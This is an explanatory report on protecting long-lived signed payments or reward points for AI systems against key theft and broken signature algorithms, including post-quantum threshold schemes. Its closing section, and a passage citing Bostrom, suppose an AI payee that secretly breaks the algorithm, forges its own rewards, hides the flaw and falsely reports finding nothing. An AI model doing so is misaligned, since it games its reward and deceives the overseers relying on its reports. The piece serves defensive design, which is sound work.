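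To protect the payee, the issuer could sign the payment now, with an earliest date of use, and leave it with an independent foundation. Later holders then couldn't block the payment by refusing to sign. But the issuer would be committed before anyone could judge the work, unless the foundation had the power to withhold the signed payment. In that case, the payee would have to trust the foundation for 20 years. Thieves would also have a long time to find a payment signed so far ahead. The root key's operators avoid this risk by normally forbidding signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead.

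For most long-term promises, it would be better to keep a public list of what the issuer owes and on what conditions. Whenever the holders or keys changed, the new holders would sign the whole list again. If they left out a promise, the payee and the auditors would find out within days, when some of the people who made the promise might still be around to object, instead of on the day the payment was due.

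## When the signature algorithm itself weakens

Even if an issuer guards its signing key perfectly, an attacker who can calculate that key from the public verification key can forge payments without going through the devices or the key holders. Bostrom described a similar danger for his reward tokens in 2014, when he wrote that a capable AI system might work out the seed, the starting number from which a random number generator had produced the tokens. It might also use a quantum computer or discover a method unknown to humans. In 2026 AI systems recovered some famous seeds and found new attacks, though not against anyone's payment key.

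### What AI systems found in 2026

In October, Anthropic's model Claude traced the seeds behind a set of elliptic curves that the US government had standardised. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds in the 1990s without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered $12,288 for the answer, reports that they came from drand48(), a common random number function, initialised from the system clock in 1997 or 1998. The seeds are public constants shared by everyone who uses the curves, so knowing their origin doesn't reveal anyone's signing key.

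A secret key made the same way would be easy to find. An attacker could try each of the about 63 million seconds in two years, calculate the verification key it would have produced, and compare that key with the issuer's. The whole search might take an hour on an ordinary computer. An HSM prevents this by drawing its random bits from physical noise.

Splitting a key among several signers doesn't protect against someone who can calculate the whole key from public data. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of the keys. Halving the strength of a scheme that should take 2^128 steps to break leaves 2^64, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, but NIST's list of proposed threshold schemes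 includes a version of HAWK for several signers, with a description dated 19 September.

The third result concerns ML-DSA, the main US standard for post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Its security depends on lattices, regular grids of points in more than a thousand dimensions, in which certain short distances are very hard to find. ML-DSA uses lattices with extra structure, which keeps its keys small. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Anthropic said this lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

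The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of more than 20 cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, as saying that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. IBM developed ML-DSA, so he isn't neutral, but Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its own attack. ML-DSA is still usable, and the panel advises choosing the highest security level an application can support.

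### The warning of 2 December

Two days later, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems now in use and called them a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*. A joint statement by the NSA and two other US agencies said recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible if the attack takes so many resources that only a few targets are worth attacking. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from those in the lattice papers.

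The agencies haven't said whether the discoveries affect ECDSA, Ed25519, RSA or another algorithm. Valsorda looked for clues in the NSA's list of algorithms that organisations should find and mark as unapproved. According to Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*, the list includes 256-bit elliptic curves and EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, but not RSA. He inferred that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Another expert, Ryan Hurst, objected that the NSA had dropped P-256, the most common 256-bit curve, in 2015 without anyone confirming an attack. That decision would explain why P-256 is on the list, but not why EdDSA is.

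Browser makers have acted on the suspicion. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject website certificates that depend on an issuing authority's P-256 key. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system. It classes P-256, Curve25519 (the curve behind Ed25519) and 2,048-bit RSA as weaker, and says Mozilla is considering larger curves or longer RSA keys as a stopgap. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that Mozilla had no inside information about the discoveries. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told CNA that nothing in the browser makers' plans indicated a practical break of P-256.

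This uncertainty is a problem for issuers because the best-tested methods for splitting a key, FROST and threshold ECDSA, usually run on 256-bit curves. The published FROST specification also has a version for a 448-bit curve, which would be a reasonable stopgap against an attack that works only on smaller curves. That version wouldn't help against a large quantum computer, which could break elliptic curves of any practical size. An issuer that pays through Bitcoin or Ethereum can't change the curve until the ledger supports another one.

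US agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace encryption methods in their most important systems and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Signatures get the extra year because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them in ten years, whereas a forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the key. NIST has since promised a faster schedule but has given no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

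An AI system that values points signed with one fixed key would still accept that key in ten years. An attacker could start trying to break the verification key as soon as the issuer published it, and could forge points whenever that succeeded. The issuer should therefore protect the signature against future attacks as urgently as others protect encrypted secrets.

### Why post-quantum signatures are hard to split

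ML-DSA resembles Schnorr's scheme. In both, the signer picks a random nonce y, computes a challenge c from the record and publishes z = y + c × s, where s is the secret key. In ML-DSA, y, s and z are long lists of numbers, and the signature is valid only if the numbers in z are small. The nonce must therefore be small too, and a small nonce can't always hide the key.

Suppose c × s is 0, 1 or 2, and the signer picks y between 0 and 10. If z is 12, anyone can tell that c × s is 2. But if z is between 2 and 10, all three values are equally plausible. The signer publishes z only if it falls in this range, and otherwise starts again with a new nonce.

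A single signer typically needs four or five attempts, which takes a fraction of a second. If five holders each had to pass such a test on their own part of the signature, with a one-in-four chance each, all five would pass only about once in 1,000 attempts. The holders would also have to keep the failed attempts from leaking information about the key. Shamir's weights are also a problem, because multiplying a small share by a large weight makes the result too big.

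Several teams are working on these problems. NIST's Threshold Call, which invites proposals for splitting cryptographic operations among several parties, had collected 60 previews by October 2026. Two proposals for threshold ML-DSA, Mithril and Quorus, appeared in the first round in January, and a third, TALUS, followed in July. Mithril uses "short shares", according to the talk title in PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*. These shares address the difficulty with Shamir's weights. The Mithril and TALUS teams both say patents may apply.

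After the previews, teams must submit full specifications, open-source code and test results. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines only after the last preview talks in October. Given how long the flaws in GG18 and GG20 went unnoticed, an issuer should be reluctant to rely on the first software for threshold ML-DSA.

Hash-based signatures use neither elliptic curves nor lattices. In the simplest kind, the signer makes two secret random numbers for each bit of the record's hash and publishes the hash of each number. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether that pair's bit is 0 or 1. A forger would have to find numbers that produce the other published hashes. Each set of pairs is safe for only one record, so SLH-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024, links an enormous number of sets to one verification key.

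Hash functions destroy the arithmetic relations that threshold signing relies on. In Schnorr's scheme, the holders can each compute a response and add the results, but the hash of a sum has no useful connection to the hashes of its parts. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) cites a proof by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that no threshold protocol for hash-based signatures can use the hash function as a black box. The holders would have to compute every internal step of the hash together on data split among them, which is far too slow for practical use. Another design has a trusted party prepare a large store of data in advance. Research continues, and NIST's list includes two hash-based proposals, Haystack and TALH.

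### Counting ordinary signatures

An issuer can avoid threshold signing by using a multisignature with ordinary post-quantum keys. Five signatures at ML-DSA's highest security level take up about 23,000 bytes, compared with 320 for five Ed25519 signatures. The difference matters mainly on a ledger that charges for data.

The holders can also use different algorithms, which limits the damage if one algorithm breaks. Under the earlier rule for shared dependencies, no algorithm should protect more than four keys in a 5-of-9 scheme. The issuer could assign ML-DSA keys to three holders, SLH-DSA keys to another three, and keys on a large elliptic curve to the remaining three. An attacker who broke one algorithm could then forge three signatures but would still need two from the other six holders. The issuer could drop the broken algorithm and continue to sign with those six.

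Any response to a broken signature algorithm would have to be quick. If each of nine holders has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker has a 0.003% chance of getting the five signatures needed. Once a break lets the attacker forge three of those signatures, only two more are needed from the remaining six holders. The chance of getting them is 3.3%, about a thousand times higher.

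### Requiring two algorithms at once

In a hybrid scheme, each payment carries two signatures from different algorithms, and the verifier accepts it only if both are valid. The review group recommends hybrids built on different mathematical foundations. If each algorithm has a 1% chance per year of breaking, the chance that a given one breaks within 20 years is 18%, and the chance that both break is 3.3%, assuming the breaks are independent.

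If the verifier accepts either signature, the attacker can use whichever algorithm breaks first, and the chance rises to 33%. Organisations are often tempted to accept either one during a migration because it keeps old equipment working. The NSA has warned against leaving old settings switched on after an upgrade, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The verifier's own program must also contain the requirement for two signatures. If the payment record states which signatures it needs, a forger can write a record that needs only one.

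The assumption that the algorithms would fail independently is doubtful. Researchers who break one algorithm may soon break another, especially if the same AI model is doing the work. A quantum computer would also break any elliptic-curve scheme, so a combination of Ed25519 and ML-DSA would depend on ML-DSA alone. Combining ML-DSA with SLH-DSA avoids this but makes signatures larger.

An issuer that already uses FROST could keep it for one half of the hybrid and collect separate ML-DSA signatures from the holders for the other. Its existing procedures would continue, and a flaw in the newer software wouldn't be enough to forge a payment. But the risk of lockout would be higher, since losing either half stops all payments. If each half has an independent 0.12% chance of being unable to sign, the chance of a lockout is about 0.24%.

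Hybrid signatures matter most for points under a fixed key, because the issuer can't repair a broken algorithm later. But from the start, the AI system would have to value only records with both signatures. If the issuer added the second signature later, it would have to retrain the system, and the system might still prefer records with only one.

### The dual gate

Porechna proposed a different method in July 2026. In the "dual gate", key holders sign with ordinary keys, as in a multisignature, but they must also jointly produce a number called a seal. The seal comes from single-use secrets, so the design partly returns to Bostrom's stock of tokens:

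1. The holders jointly create a batch of slots, one for each future payment. Each slot has two random secrets, k₁ and k₂, which the holders split with Shamir's method. The verifier stores a commitment to the shares, based on hashes that don't reveal them.
2. For each payment, everyone computes a number x by hashing the record together with the slot's number.
3. Each approving holder i computes σᵢ = k₁ᵢ × x + k₂ᵢ from their two shares. They send this result and the shares themselves to the verifier, signed with their ordinary key.
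4. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the shares with the commitment, and combines at least t results into the seal. It then marks the slot as used.

The seal is

σ = k₁ × x + k₂

calculated modulo a prime of about 77 digits. In a toy version modulo 17, with a threshold of two, let k₁ = 7 and k₂ = 4. Holder 1 has the shares 10 and 5, and holder 3 has 16 and 7. If x = 5, the seal should be 7 × 5 + 4 = 39, or 5. Holder 1 sends 10 × 5 + 5 = 55, or 4, and holder 3 sends 16 × 5 + 7 = 87, or 2. With the same weights as before, the verifier gets 10 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 56, which also leaves a remainder of 5.

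A thief who has t signing keys can produce any payment under an ordinary multisignature. Under the dual gate, the thief would also need t holders' shares for an unused slot, and a made-up share wouldn't match the commitment. The shares can be stored separately from the signing keys, so stealing one doesn't automatically give access to the other. Breaking the signature algorithm is equivalent to stealing everyone's signing keys at once, so the same protection applies.

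Porechna describes an exception that is serious for signed payments. Approving a payment reveals the holder's shares for that slot. If t holders have approved a payment but the verifier hasn't yet received the approvals, an attacker with those holders' signing keys can reuse the revealed shares for a different record. A payee that has broken the signature algorithm and controls the network between the holders and the verifier could earn a payment of 50 units, intercept the approvals and turn them into a payment of 5,000. To prevent this, the issuer would need to encrypt the approvals or deliver them by a route the payee doesn't control.

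The design also requires the verifier to run a special program and keep a reliable record of used slots. If two copies of the verifier kept separate records, each might accept a payment from the same slot. An ordinary ledger account can't check a seal. An HSM could check it and then sign with a master key, but the scheme would again depend on one device and one signature algorithm.

Preparing the slots requires fairly little data. With 20 holders, each holder sends about 12 megabytes for a batch of 10,000 slots. At 1,000 payments a week, 20 years of slots would take about 1.2 gigabytes per holder. But refreshing the shares changes the commitment, and the verifier has to accept the new one. An AI system that accepted only the original commitment would not benefit from share refresh, and payments to it would end when the slots ran out.

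Porechna works for EternaX Labs, which has published demonstration code for the design, so the favourable comparison with other methods comes from an interested party. The security proof covers only attackers who choose their victims before the setup. The paper does not settle which existing protocol could safely create the shares. According to the paper, bribing or coercing t holders defeats the design.

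The methods would respond to a broken algorithm as follows.

| Method | If elliptic curves fail | If ML-DSA fails | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROST | Attacker can forge | No effect | Specification and software exist |
| Threshold ML-DSA | No effect | Attacker can forge | Proposals under development |
| 5-of-9 multisignature with three algorithms | Attacker needs two more signatures | Attacker needs two more signatures | Possible with ordinary keys |
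| Hybrid of FROST and separate ML-DSA signatures | ML-DSA still protects | FROST still protects | Possible with existing parts |
| Dual gate with ML-DSA keys | No effect | Attacker needs unused shares or intercepted approvals | Demonstration code |

For vouchers, a multisignature with several algorithms seems the best choice today, because the foundation can update its list of keys and no holder needs experimental software. For points, a hybrid of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA with separate signatures from each holder is more likely to last for decades. But it gives up the advantage of threshold signatures, which keep the same verification key when holders change.

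### A payee that finds the flaw first

People learned about this year's discoveries because AI companies chose to report them. According to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026), Anthropic privately showed its lattice results to several cryptographers in November before publishing them. A payee that found a flaw in the algorithm protecting its payments would have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the flaw would end its chance to forge payments.

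If the payments are points, the system could privately give itself any number of them. The issuer would find no missing share, no compromised device and no suspicious entry in its log. The system might keep working normally to avoid an investigation, but the threat to withhold payment would no longer influence it.

If a foundation redeems only vouchers in the public log, the issuer can notice a payment it never decided on. The issuer should then switch to a different signature algorithm unless it can show how someone obtained the key. A stolen key is the obvious explanation, but the forger may have broken the algorithm instead, in which case they could also break a new key made with it.

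The issuer can prepare for a weakening signature algorithm by using a different algorithm for the reserve key in pre-rotation. An attacker can't start calculating that signing key from the published hash. Once an attacker can forge a holder's signature, a multisignature no longer proves that the holder took part, so the issuer must also be careful about whom it blames.

The issuer could offer the AI system a reward for reporting flaws. A reward in points would be worthless to a system that can forge points. Money could work if the issuer paid it through a bank and limited what a forger could take. Under the cap and delay in the earlier example, a forger gets about $14,000, so an offer of $100,000 would be more attractive. The system would still have to trust the issuer to pay after learning about the flaw.

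The issuer can also have other AI models attack the algorithm regularly. The review group has urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Such reports would help an issuer judge whether an algorithm had survived a serious attack. A report from the payee, or from another copy of the same model, would be much weaker evidence, because a model hiding a flaw would also report finding nothing.
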